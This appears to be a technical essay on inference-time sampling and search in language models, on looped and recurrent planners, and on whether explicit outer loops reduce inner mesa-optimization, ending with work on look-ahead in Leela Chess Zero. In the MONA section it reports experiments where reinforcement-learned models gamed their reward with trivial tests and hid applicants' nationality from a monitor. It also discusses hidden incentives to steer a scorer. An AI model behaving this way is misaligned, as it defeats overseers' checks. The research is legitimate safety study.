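For the two Qwen models, power sampling came within four points of GRPO on mathematics and beat it on programming, which GRPO had not trained on. That is impressive for a method with no training, but low temperature alone accounts for much of the improvement, including 19 of the 25 points that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained on MATH500. With Phi, power sampling beat GRPO by 60 points on programming, but this is mostly due to a poor GRPO model, which scored lower than the model it started from.

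Power sampling had a clearer advantage when Karan and Du allowed several attempts per problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. On MATH500, the GRPO model's success rate levelled off as the number of attempts grew, while power sampling eventually matched the original model's higher rate. Sharpening at run time does not change the weights, so less likely answers remain available.

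### Making the sampler faster

The revisions in Karan and Du's chain have to happen one after another. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-SMC*, replaced the chain with sequential Monte Carlo, which extends 64 answers in parallel. Each particle draws its next token at a temperature of 1/4, so a token v has proposal probability p(v)⁴ / Σ p(u)⁴, where the sum runs over all possible next tokens u. Dividing the target's factor p(v)⁴ by this gives the update to the weight:

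weight update = Σ p(u)⁴

The weight update depends only on the model's confidence at that point, not on which token was chosen. The update is 0.66 if the model splits its probability 90–10 between two tokens, and 0.125 if it splits it evenly. Particles that pass through uncertain points therefore lose weight, and the loop replaces them with copies of more confident ones. Azizi and colleagues proved that no other proposal that ignores future tokens makes the weights as stable at each step.

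On MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.5% with Power-SMC and 70.6% with Karan and Du's Metropolis–Hastings chain. Power-SMC took 1.6 times as long as ordinary generation, while the chain took 28 times as long. Across four benchmarks with this model, Power-SMC was 7 to 40 times faster than the chain. It doesn't save computation, since its 64 parallel answers contain far more tokens than the chain generates, but it takes less time because a GPU can process those answers together.

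*Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) directly estimates the look-ahead part of the optimal twist function. For each promising next token, the method generates several continuations, raises each one's probability to the power α − 1, and averages the results. It then multiplies the token's low-temperature score by that average. In the example with A and B, the average is 1 after A and 1/27 after B, and multiplying by these values turns the low-temperature preference into the power-sampling one. The method cut waiting time more than tenfold compared with MCMC.

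Other work kept the sampling chain but changed where it revises an answer. A proof may depend on an early choice between induction and contradiction, followed by hundreds of tokens of routine work. If that choice falls in the first 10 tokens of a 1,000-token answer, a sampler that picks its cut point at random will cut early enough to reconsider it once in 100 tries on average. The rest of the time, it rewrites details of the same proof.

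Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points*, cut an answer where the model's uncertainty about the next token suddenly rises. To check that such points are real decisions, they regenerated answers from positions with large and small rises. Of the answers regenerated from each position, 63% were distinct where the rise was large and 47% where it was small. They also proved that, in an idealised tree of answers with evenly balanced choices, the number of revisions needed grows with the number of decisions if the cuts are made at decisions, and with the length of the answer divided by the position of the first decision if the cuts are random.

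Choosing cuts by uncertainty makes the proposals asymmetric, since a revision can change where the uncertain points are. Zhou and colleagues correct for this by including the ratio of the probabilities of choosing the cut before and after the revision in the acceptance rule, which keeps the target distribution the same. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.9% with their method and 67.4% with random cuts.

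The sampler in *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also revises at uncertain points. It skips blocks where the model is confident throughout and tries five replacements at a time, which made it up to 12.6 times faster than the original chain. But it omits the ratio that Zhou and colleagues include, so it no longer converges to the exact target. Guo and colleagues measured the omitted factor and found that its effect was small and in no consistent direction. When they restricted revisions to the current block, the likelihoods of the answers were statistically indistinguishable from those of the exact method. When they allowed revisions anywhere in the answer, the likelihoods were higher than they should have been, and accuracy on mathematics and science was also higher.

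It's odd for a sampler to do better by missing its target in this way. It suggests the benefit may come from finding likely answers rather than sampling them in the right proportions.

### Does the power target deserve the credit?

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) argue in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that none of these samplers gets close to the target with a realistic amount of computation. As α increased, the Metropolis–Hastings chain accepted almost any revision that raised the likelihood and few that lowered it, much like hill climbing. In Power-SMC, the effective sample size fell from 64 to about 8 within 64 tokens of a reset, and by the end the 64 answers had only six distinct beginnings. Ji and colleagues' averages depend almost entirely on the single best continuation, because the log-likelihoods of long continuations can differ by hundreds of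 nats.

Talwar and colleagues tested whether the weights mattered by replacing them with a cruder rule, which keeps the four most likely of 16 partial answers every 64 tokens and copies them. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.0% with this rule and 70.6% with Power-SMC, and its instruction-tuned version scored 76.9% with both. On GPQA the crude rule did worse than Power-SMC, but generating 16 complete answers and picking the one with the highest average log-probability per token did slightly better for all three models. Azizi and colleagues had found that picking the most likely of 64 complete answers was clearly worse than Power-SMC on mathematics. That is compatible with the MATH500 results, because the crude rule, unlike that baseline, discards weak partial answers along the way.

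Talwar and colleagues then tested the same power target, π, with the search trained into the network instead of run in a loop. They started from the model at low temperature and fine-tuned it to supply the missing look-ahead by minimising KL(q ‖ π), where q is the trained network's distribution.

| Model | Benchmark | Low temperature | Power-SMC | Trained to match the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
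| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH500 | 75.4 | 76.9 | 78.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GPQA | 35.1 | 35.8 | 41.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH500 | 41.7 | 46.6 | 43.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | GPQA | 29.4 | 28.0 | 29.2 |

Training gave the best results for one model and little benefit for the other. With the untuned Qwen2.5-7B, it failed altogether, and the network collapsed into answers that were far too short. (This direction of KL divergence also tolerates a network that covers only part of the target, so the trained versions may be narrower than they should be.)

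The collapse follows from the target. Every extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1. If each token has probability 0.9, a particular answer of 100 tokens is about 38,000 times as probable as a particular answer of 200. The model can still write mostly long answers, because there are so many more of them. Raising the probabilities to the fourth power increases the ratio to about 2 × 10^18, and the greater number of long answers may no longer make up for it. Talwar and colleagues point out that the samplers avoided this problem because they failed to converge.

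Power sampling can also make voting less accurate, where a user takes several samples and goes with the most common answer. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found that it lowered the accuracy of such votes in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 18.5 points. In the example with A and B, suppose the three endings after B all reach the same correct result and A leads to a wrong one. The original model reaches the correct result 60% of the time, so a vote over many samples gets it right. Power sampling reaches it only 16% of the time, because it scores each route separately and favours the single most likely one.

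Zhang and colleagues tested the original Metropolis–Hastings version on harder problems and limited every method to 8,192 tokens. The scores are percentages for Qwen3-4B-Base, and *greedy* means always taking the most likely next token.

| Benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Greedy | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 73.5 | 84.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 16.7 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
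| AIME 2025 | 9.6 | 13.3 | 13.8 | 22.9 |

Power sampling gave a small gain on the easier benchmark and no consistent gain on AIME. With the 8-billion-parameter version of the model, it did slightly worse than ordinary sampling and greedy generation on both AIME sets. Power sampling also raised the share of AIME answers that never reached a final result from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repetitive text is highly predictable, so a target that rewards likelihood can easily favour it.

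Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, reported gains on the 2026 AIME. The same 8-billion-parameter model scored 3.2% with ordinary sampling, 9.5% with random cuts and 10.3% with their own method. Much of the difference between the two papers' results probably comes from the baseline. Zhou and colleagues' ordinary sampling used a temperature of 1, while Zhang and colleagues used 0.6 and excluded the least likely tokens. Compared with low-temperature sampling, which scored 6.4%, power sampling solved about one more problem out of 30.

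Zhang and colleagues ran the original model alongside the one trained with reinforcement learning. The original model chose every token except at the roughly 4% of positions where the two models' first choices differed, where they used the trained model's choice. This combination recovered 90.5% of the improvement from training on AIME. The trained model's advantage therefore seems to lie in a small number of decisions, but sharpening, which raises the original model's probabilities to a power, doesn't produce those decisions.

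For mathematics, search trained into the network does better than these samplers. This doesn't show that outer loops are worse in general, because the power target contains no information about whether an answer is correct, while reinforcement learning trains on that information. Samplers that use a reward model or unit tests during the search, such as the one by Markovic-Voronov and colleagues, have better information. The comparison also leaves out the computation used for training. Karan and Du estimate that their sampler generates about as many tokens as one pass of GRPO over a dataset of the same size, so someone with only a few questions can use sampling instead of training.

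### Repeating computation on a hidden state

A network can also iterate without writing anything down. If x is the query and z is the network's hidden state, each pass of a *looped* model computes

z_new = f(z_old, x)

with the same trained function f every time, so extra passes need no extra parameters. After enough passes, another part of the network turns the state into an answer.

The ancient method for finding the square root of 2 has this form. It starts with a guess z and repeatedly replaces z with the average of z and 2/z. A first guess of 1 becomes 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.41422. Each repetition applies the same rule and improves the state, z. In a looped network, training has to find the rule, and the state is a long list of numbers with no agreed meaning.

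*Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) describes several families of these models. The general language models repeat a shared block of layers and can repeat it more times to do more computation. Some puzzle solvers have two modules that update at different speeds, while the Tiny Recursive Model uses a single small network to refine both a hidden state and its current answer. Other designs look for a *fixed point*, a state that another pass would leave unchanged, and one of them stops when it reaches that state.

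Reaching a fixed point guarantees less than a sampler does. It shows that the computation has settled, but not that the answer is right. For example, the square-root rule also settles on −1.414 if the first guess is −1. Metropolis–Hastings can stay in the wrong region for a long time too, but its code specifies the distribution it will eventually reach.

### A planner inside a Sokoban network

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable, and good play requires planning. Several groups have studied the DRC, a recurrent network that learned the game by reinforcement learning. It has no built-in search procedure or model of how moves change the board. It has three layers with memory, runs through all of them three times before each move, and carries its hidden state over to the next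 move. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that the DRC rivals agents such as MuZero, which plans with an explicit tree search over a learned model.

The first sign of planning was that the network performs better with extra thinking time. If it processes the opening position ten times before moving, its success rate rises by 4.7%. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that the plan inside the network also becomes a better predictor of its later moves during this time. However, its thinking time does not correlate with the number of positions that A*, a classical search algorithm, examines, so the network probably isn't running anything like A*.

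*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush et al., 2025) looked in the network's hidden state for concepts that would be useful for planning. It found that the network forms plans internally and that altering these plans steers the agent.

Taufeeque and colleagues then worked out how the network builds its plans. The hidden state consists of 96 *channels*, each a grid laid over the board, and they identified 59 that store the planned route. For instance, a high value on a square in a "right" channel means that a box or the player will later move right from that square. To test this, they erased the stored values of these channels at each step and let the network recompute them from the current position alone. The success rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 random route channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the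 larger number of route channels doesn't explain the difference.

They also edited the channels to make the network choose a different move. This worked 86% of the time for the channels that represent box movements, but only 53% of the time for those that represent the player's own movements, probably because the player channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box.

The weights between channels build the route as follows:

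1. They mark short pieces of path next to the boxes and the targets.
2. With each pass they extend these pieces by a square or so, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, turning when they can't continue straight.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked path and erase its last few steps, so that an alternative can emerge.
4. Where two paths conflict, the one with stronger values suppresses the other.

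This amounts to a search from both ends with backtracking, which the network learned in training. The researchers understood the search well enough to modify it. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 level when they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, which let it sustain longer paths. They found similar channels and weights in four other networks they trained separately.

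So ordinary training can produce an iterative search when the task rewards planning and the network has a way to repeat its computation. (Researchers have also found look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero, a chess network that normally works with an explicit search.)

### What each design leaves to read

An explicit tree search can store every position it considered, along with its network value and visit count. Someone who doubts a chess move can find the line of play that made it look good and check its positions against the real rules. A power sampler can record each cut, the text before and after it, both likelihoods and the decision. Karan and Du's settings produce about 40 such decisions for an answer of average length, few enough to read. But the score in each entry is only the model's likelihood for the text, so the record can show that one proof scored 12 nats higher than another but not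 why.

Internal search in chess writes out its tree in a fixed format, so a program can check that the moves are legal and that the values were carried up correctly. Most reasoning text has no such format, and its effect on the model may have little to do with its meaning. Zhang and colleagues forced the original model to begin each AIME answer with "Alright", as the trained model does. This recovered 35% of the improvement from reinforcement learning, although the word has no mathematical content and reading it would explain little about why the answers improved.

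A hidden state is the hardest to read. In Sokoban, the channels line up with the squares of the board, so researchers could see a planned route as a line across it. Even there, they could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels, and they needed experiments on the network to confirm what most of the others did. A looped language model's state has no board to be compared with, so researchers must work out what the numbers represent before they can read its intermediate steps.

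## Does an explicit loop reduce the pressure for optimization inside the proposal network?

The safety case for an outer loop rests partly on running the search in readable code and partly on the hope that training puts less pressure on the network inside the loop to search on its own. Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that if programmers write the search procedure by hand and the network supplies only the objective, the network needs to do less optimization as the explicit search gets stronger. Their example was hard-coded Monte Carlo tree search. The same reasoning should apply to a network that supplies proposals.

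The claim is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the paper's own mathematical model. It needs extra assumptions, and whether they hold depends a lot on the network's training.

### The toy model

Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits, where each bit cuts the set of remaining options in half. Picking out one option among 1,024 therefore takes ten bits. They imagine a system that faces N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy, and a training process that can apply P bits in total. Training can use those bits in two ways:

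- It can tune heuristics for particular situations, in which case it has to divide the work among all N.
- It can build a search procedure that applies x bits to whatever situation comes up. Building it takes f(x) bits, but the result works everywhere.

The optimization that each situation receives is then

(P − f(x)) / N + x

and the model assumes that training picks the x that makes this as large as possible.

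As an invented example, let P be 10,000, N be 100 and f(x) be x². With no run-time search, each situation gets 100 bits of tuning. With x = 50, the search procedure takes 2,500 bits to build, which leaves 75 bits of tuning per situation. Adding the 50 bits from search gives a total of 125. This is the maximum, because another bit of search would take more than 100 bits to build and so remove more than one bit of tuning from each situation. With only ten kinds of situation, the best x falls to 5. This is the paper's argument that diverse environments favour mesa-optimizers.

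Now put the network inside an outer loop that contributes s bits of its own:

(P − f(x)) / N + x + s

Since s doesn't depend on x, the best x is still 50. With s = 20, the total rises from 125 to 145, and the network searches as much as before. In this model every extra bit is as useful as the last, so help from outside doesn't replace any of the network's own search.

### When outside help does replace inner search

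Suppose instead that extra bits matter less and less, with the error at 1 for 100 bits and halving with every ten bits after that. Diminishing returns alone don't lower the best x, because the x that gives the most bits still gives the lowest error, and that x is still 50. The loop does leave training with less to gain from reaching it. For the best x to fall, inner search must also carry a penalty that doesn't shrink along with the error. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on computation time to discourage mesa-optimization, so suppose training minimizes the error plus 0.01 for every bit of run-time search.

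Alternatively, the system may only have to reach a fixed level of accuracy, say 120 bits, and training may produce the least inner search that achieves it. The table shows how many bits of inner search training would produce under each assumption.

| Bits from the loop | Every bit equally useful | Diminishing returns and a time penalty | Fixed target of 120 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 24 | 28 |
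| 10 | 50 | 15 | 11 |
| 20 | 50 | 6 | 0 |
| 30 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

So the claim can hold, and the effect can be large. But the assumption of a fixed target is fragile. With 20 bits from the loop, any x from 0 to 100 reaches 120 bits, so a network can meet the target with or without inner search. Developers also tend to respond to better tools by attempting harder problems. If they add a 20-bit loop and raise the target to 140, the network is back to 28 bits of inner search.

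### How many bits can a loop supply?

The following calculation is new, but it uses a standard bound. The simplest loop draws K candidates from the network and keeps one. If the network proposes a particular answer with probability p, that answer is among the K draws with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K, which is at most K × p. The loop can only return an answer it has drawn, so selection can raise an answer's probability at most K-fold.

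*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) uses the same expression as an upper limit on how far picking the best of n answers can move a language model from its original distribution. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives this limit, measured in KL divergence, as ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 8.5 bits for 1,000 answers. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) shows that a softer rule, which favours good answers without always taking the best one, stays within ln n.

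With K = 1,000, the loop supplies at most about ten bits. Suppose a good answer is 60 bits from the prior, meaning the prior gives it a probability of 2^−60, or about one in 10^18. For a 63% chance of drawing it in 1,000 tries, the network must propose it about once in 1,000 draws, so the network must supply about 50 of the 60 bits. A million draws would contribute only about 20 bits, since doubling the number of draws adds one bit. A Metropolis–Hastings chain with independent proposals has the same limit, because it can only end on a candidate it has drawn or on its starting point.

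Sequential Monte Carlo can contribute more because it selects repeatedly. With 64 particles, the chance that at least one with the right beginning also gets the next piece right is at most 64 times the network's probability for that piece. Each stage can therefore contribute up to six bits, and ten stages up to 60, which would cover the whole gap.

The example of strings of ones can be extended to 60 digits, with a fair coin as the proposal. A single string drawn without checks would be all ones about once in 10^18 tries. If the loop checks the 64 particles after every six digits, at least one particle passes each check 63% of the time, and all ten checks succeed about 1% of the time. If the loop checks after every three digits, it succeeds more than 99% of the time.

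This depends on informative intermediate scores. If the scores don't distinguish good beginnings from bad ones, the first nine rounds of selection are random and only the last one helps. The loop then supplies at most six bits, and the network has to supply the other 54.

If nobody can write a check for the proposals, a network has to score them, so the judgement stays in a network even when the iteration runs in code.

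A learned score also changes the toy model, because s now depends on how good the network is. If the same network proposes and scores, and each bit of its internal search also adds 0.2 bits to what the loop achieves, the total becomes (P − f(x))/N + 1.2x + 20. The best x rises from 50 to 60, so a loop that relies on the network's judgement can reward better judgement more than having no loop would.

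### Supplying bits without searching

The figure of fifty bits describes only the network's output, not how much optimization the network does to produce it. A network that has learned to write 1 every time supplies all 60 bits for the strings of ones without evaluating any alternatives, because the search happened during training.

Hubinger and colleagues make the same point with two examples. Simple rules can play perfect tic-tac-toe, so a system that learns the game doesn't need to search. A model that stores a separate answer for every input can never be a mesa-optimizer, however good its answers are. Many models in 2019 used vastly more computation in training than at run time. For these models, they thought it was generally better for training to do most of the optimization and produce a network of tuned heuristics.

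In the toy model, heuristics supply the (P − f(x))/N term. With P = 10,000 and 100 kinds of situation, they can provide 100 bits per situation, twice the 50 that the loop leaves to the network. With 1,000 kinds of situation, they can provide only ten. Even with ten bits from the loop, the network then needs about 42 bits of run-time search to bring the total to 60. So the pressure to search inside the network is strongest when good answers are rare, situations have little in common, and the loop has no informative way to compare partial answers.

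Some tasks have no useful heuristics, such as finding a password from its cryptographic hash. The hash function removes any pattern that a network could learn, so finding the password requires trying candidates. A single pass through a network can try only a few, so the search would naturally stay in the explicit loop.

### A good proposal has to predict the future

In sequential Monte Carlo, the network would supply the proposal. The ideal proposal depends on the optimal twist function, which is the expected final score of a partial candidate. In reinforcement learning, a prediction of future reward from the present state is called a *value function*.

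*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) relates its method to reinforcement learning. If the final score is the reward, the optimal twist is the value function of the base model itself. The paper compares the twist to a critic, which evaluates states, and the proposal to an actor, which chooses actions.

A network can judge whether a partial text is likely to succeed without planning the rest of it, just as a football fan can tell that a team leading 3–0 will probably win without working out a single pass. One way to train a twist is to let the base model finish many partial texts, record which completions succeed, and teach a network to predict success from the partial text alone. Zhao and colleagues describe an earlier method, FUDGE, that treats this as ordinary classification. A network trained this way might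 rely entirely on heuristics.

The difference between judging and planning gets smaller when the score strongly favours rare successes. A common choice is exp(βr), where r is the reward and β sets how heavily it counts. The *soft value* of a partial candidate is then

(1/β) × ln( average of exp(βr) over the base model's completions )

Suppose one completion in 1,000 earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn nothing. The soft value is 0.002 when β is 1, 0.65 when β is 20, and 0.93 when β is 100. At high β, the value depends almost entirely on whether a good completion exists, however rare it is, and recognizing that one exists can be nearly as hard as finding it.

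Ordinary text prediction involves the same kind of look-ahead. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) derives the next-token probabilities that exactly reproduce a given score for complete texts. Each token's score must equal its immediate score plus the soft value of everything that could follow. Power sampling needs look-ahead for the same reason.

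Computing those probabilities directly would require an intractable sum over continuations. Training avoids this sum by learning the probabilities from example texts. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes autoregressive models, which generate one piece at a time, as samplers that use learned probabilities in place of intractable sums over later pieces.

Blondel and colleagues proved that perfect next-token training would reach the exact probabilities, including the look-ahead. In tests on tiny language models, a next-token model and a model that scored whole texts reached the same minimum loss. They conclude that when language models fail to plan, it is because that minimum is hard to reach, not because of the training objective. But the theorem assumes a network that can represent any function, and they acknowledge that it doesn't account for optimization and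 approximation errors. They also point out that a next-token network must learn both the immediate score and the value of all possible futures while seeing only the past.

An outer loop can make up for errors in that second part by using more particles, so designers can choose how much look-ahead the network must do.

### What different training signals reward

The same loop can put very different pressures on a network, depending on how the network is trained. The pressure is weakest when the network learns to match a local conditional distribution, like the networks Wang and colleagues trained to imitate block Gibbs updates. The loss scores each call separately, on inputs from a simulator. Looking ahead can lower the loss as far as the exact conditional requires it, but the loss does not reward a proposal for making the network's own later calls easier.

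Training the network to maximize the loop's final result gives an early proposal credit for everything it leads to, which rewards planning across calls. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes ordinary reinforcement learning as approximately solving a planning problem over the whole sequence of actions. It proves that an agent trained this way has an incentive to control all later states and rewards, while an agent optimized one step at a time has an incentive to control only the current ones.

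In one of their experiments, a language model first wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward depended on whether the tests were correct, but not on how well they covered the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that all had the same answer, which made the code trivial. The model earned a high training reward, but its code did badly on a proper set of tests. When they trained each step only on its own reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful the step would be later, the model earned a lower training reward but wrote much better code.

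Similarly, if a network does the scoring in a sampler, a proposal network trained on the final score could learn to make early proposals that steer the loop towards answers the scorer overrates. Local matching removes the reward for arranging this across calls, but an accurate local proposal still leads to the overrated answers if the target distribution itself favours them. Farquhar and colleagues found a related problem with their own method, in which multi-step cheating could return when the overseer's judgement depended on actual outcomes. A twist function learned from final scores depends on outcomes in the same way.

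The claim that explicit search makes inner search unnecessary is probably weakest when the network is trained to imitate the loop's *output*. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, trains its policy network to reproduce the choices of its tree search. As in local matching, the loss scores each call separately, but the target is now the result of evaluating many positions, and the network has to produce it in one pass. As the network improves, so does the search it guides, and the target gets harder to match. The explicit search reduces the work the network has to do during a game, but training pushes the network to match the search's result without the search's help.

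Developers can also reward planning across calls by accident. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, gave a learner two random numbers to predict. Both averaged zero, so zero was the best prediction for each. However, predicting more than 0.5 for one of them made the other less variable, and so easier to predict, on the next round. Learners trained only on their immediate error did not exploit this effect. Adding an outer process that repeatedly replaced the worst fifth of the learners with copies of the best could produce learners that did.

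Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, fixed the problem in this test but didn't work well in a more complicated simulation of a news recommender.

A team that trains a proposal network on local targets but keeps the version that does best in the full loop is running a mild form of the same process. The K-fold bound applies here too, so picking the best of 16 versions once can make any trait at most 16 times as likely, which is four bits. Selecting repeatedly, as Krueger and colleagues did, has no such small limit.

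### Memory between calls

If a network keeps a hidden state between calls, it can do work in one call that is useful only in a later one. Hubinger and colleagues expect this to favour mesa-optimization, because a search can save its intermediate results and continue from them. A 50-layer network can take 50 consecutive steps in one call, or 50,000 if it carries its hidden state through 1,000 calls.

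With memory, local training can also reward computation that helps later predictions. A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, can read the hidden states it computed for earlier tokens, so during training the error on a later token adjusts how the network processes earlier ones, even though the loss scores each prediction separately. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) calls it *pre-caching* when a model computes something useless for the present prediction because it will help with a later one. The paper uses *breadcrumbs* for the alternative, in which features computed for the present prediction also happen to be useful later.

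To separate the two, they trained models without using errors on later tokens to adjust the processing of earlier ones. These *myopic* models can still read earlier hidden states, but training never rewards them for preparing information for later tokens.

The first task requires preparation. At each position the model receives a number x and a switch. If the switch is off, the correct output is x. If it is on, the correct output is the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. A small network has difficulty computing all ten sines at once, but it can easily compute one at each position and save it for later. With the switch on 30% of the time, the ordinary model's error was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03. Always answering zero would have given an error of 1.26.

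The effect was much smaller on natural text. For a GPT-2-sized model (124 million parameters), the loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A model that couldn't use earlier hidden states at all had a loss of 5.33, so most of the benefit of memory came from breadcrumbs. But Wu and colleagues found that pre-caching mattered more in larger models and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters, which is far fewer than current models have.

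Deleting a language model's stored hidden states between sampler calls would not prevent pre-caching, because the model recomputes them from the text each time. Myopic training would remove the reward for pre-caching, but with some loss of accuracy. A network that proposes whole candidates from the evidence alone avoids this problem because no information passes between its calls.

A proposal network with no hidden memory can still pass information from one call to the next through the candidate. In another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a model reviewed loan applications in two steps, while a monitor checked the text passed between the steps for references to the applicant's nationality. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to encode the nationality in a form the monitor missed. A proposal network could likewise hide information in a partial candidate, but only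 training that spans several calls would reward it for this.

### Direct and amortized optimization

Much of the disagreement about inner search turns on a distinction between *direct* and *amortized* optimization. A direct optimizer works on each new problem when it arrives, by comparing options:

answer = the option a with the highest score(a, problem)

An amortized optimizer, like amortized inference, does its work in training and then simply applies the function f that it learned:

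answer = f(problem)

Tree search is direct and a proposal network is amortized, so AlphaGo combines the two.

Direct and amortized optimizers are dangerous in different ways. With more computation, a direct optimizer can find solutions unlike any that came before, so its safety depends almost entirely on whether its objective is right. More computation in training brings an amortized optimizer closer to the pattern in its data, and the main danger is that it generalizes badly to new cases. A design that keeps direct optimization in code and uses networks only for amortized guesses would let people inspect the direct optimizer's objective.

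This works only if the network is fully amortized. Training might favor a network that computes f by running a small direct search internally, which is the worry about mesa-optimizers. People who think this is unlikely point out that search usually involves repetition and branching, whereas one pass through a feed-forward network has a fixed number of steps and no loops.

Critics reply that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimizer needs. A wide layer could represent many options in parallel, and the next few layers could score them and pick one, which would be a shallow search. The term "amortized" describes how a network was trained and leaves open what it learned to do. A language model also iterates when it takes its own output as input.

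### Does gradient descent favour inner search?

Hubinger and colleagues' second reason to expect mesa-optimizers, besides diverse environments, is that training tends to prefer simple solutions, and a search procedure is a very compact way to describe complicated behaviour. For example, a list of every turn through a long maze is much longer than a program that can solve any maze.

The essay *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues that this confuses short programs with efficient ones. Human programmers like short programs because their time is valuable. Gradient descent, the usual method for training networks, instead adjusts the weights to get the best result from a fixed amount of computation and memory, for example 50 consecutive steps, 100 million multiplications per step and 100 kilobytes of memory. Search uses computation and memory that could have gone into better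 heuristics, and its shorter description does little to make up for that.

The toy model left out a drawback of inner search that this argument includes. Inner search takes up room in the network, which is a drawback even without an explicit time penalty. If an outer loop is already searching, the benefit of inner search may be too small to justify the room it takes up.

A similar trade-off arises when the computation for each query is fixed. If the proposal network takes twice as long, the loop has time for half as many draws and contributes one bit less, so the slower proposals are worthwhile only if they add more than one bit. An internal search that generates m candidates and keeps the best takes about m times as long and adds at most log₂ m bits, so it can't beat doing the same thing in the loop. To be useful, internal search has to be more efficient than that, for instance by sharing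 work between candidates or dropping bad ones early. An outer loop therefore removes most of the reason for generating and selecting candidates inside the network, but much less of the reason for more efficient search there.

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* allows for exceptions. In randomized mazes and other settings with few patterns to exploit, search may be the best use of the computation, and a network may well learn it. Sokoban seems to be such a setting, and the DRC network did learn to search there, though it could also repeat its computation, which a single feed-forward pass can't. The essay's argument also covers only processes that evaluate many candidates, so a network could still pursue goals in other ways, as a thermostat does by comparing the current temperature with the desired one.

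The main objection in the comments is that this definition of search is too narrow. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, uses the word for any general method that takes an objective and returns a plan that scores well on it. People usually solve problems by breaking them into parts, using analogies, and considering perhaps a few dozen possibilities, rather than by listing options and evaluating each one. A network that did the same would need far less computation than a brute-force search, so the efficiency argument against it would be weaker. Another commenter expects networks to end up using many heuristics to guide a small amount of search.

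When asked for an example of great skill without search, the essay's author named AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft, and said it very likely doesn't evaluate many possibilities before it acts. The author was less confident about AlphaZero's policy network, but guessed that it doesn't search either. The author added that a network trained to imitate the results of a search might fail in unfamiliar situations in much the same way as a network that does search.

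## What have researchers found inside networks trained alongside an explicit search?

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine modelled on AlphaZero, is a useful test of whether an outer loop keeps look-ahead out of the network it calls. Its tree search uses a neural network to propose moves and evaluate positions. Since the search looks ahead, the network could in principle rely on general features of the board. But Leela's training also rewards the network for reproducing the search's conclusions, which favours learning to look ahead.

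### A network that learns to match its own search

Before each move in a training game, Leela runs a tree search from the current position. Promising moves get more visits, and each move's share of the visits becomes the training target for the network's *policy head*, the part that assigns probabilities to moves. If the search visits move A 600 times, B 150 times and C 50 times, the targets are 0.75, 0.19 and 0.06. As Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) explain in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, training minimizes the cross-entropy

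−Σ target(move) × log policy(move)

This is lowest when the policy equals the visit shares. A second output, the *value head*, uses the same layers to predict the result of the game.

As in AlphaZero, training is designed to distill the search into the network. Most of the research concerns one version, which has 15 layers and about 100 million parameters and learned from the search records of an earlier Leela network.

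### Evidence of look-ahead

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, asked whether this network represents its own future moves and uses them to choose its current one. They switched off the tree search and studied single passes through the network. The network keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so they could alter its information about one square at one layer.

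In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White then moves a rook to h4 with checkmate. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third. They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess and kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

- A much smaller network gave each of the solver's moves a probability of at most 10%.
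- Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%.
- The small network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so the reply was fairly predictable.

This left 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%, that were hard to solve on first impressions and had one clear line of play.

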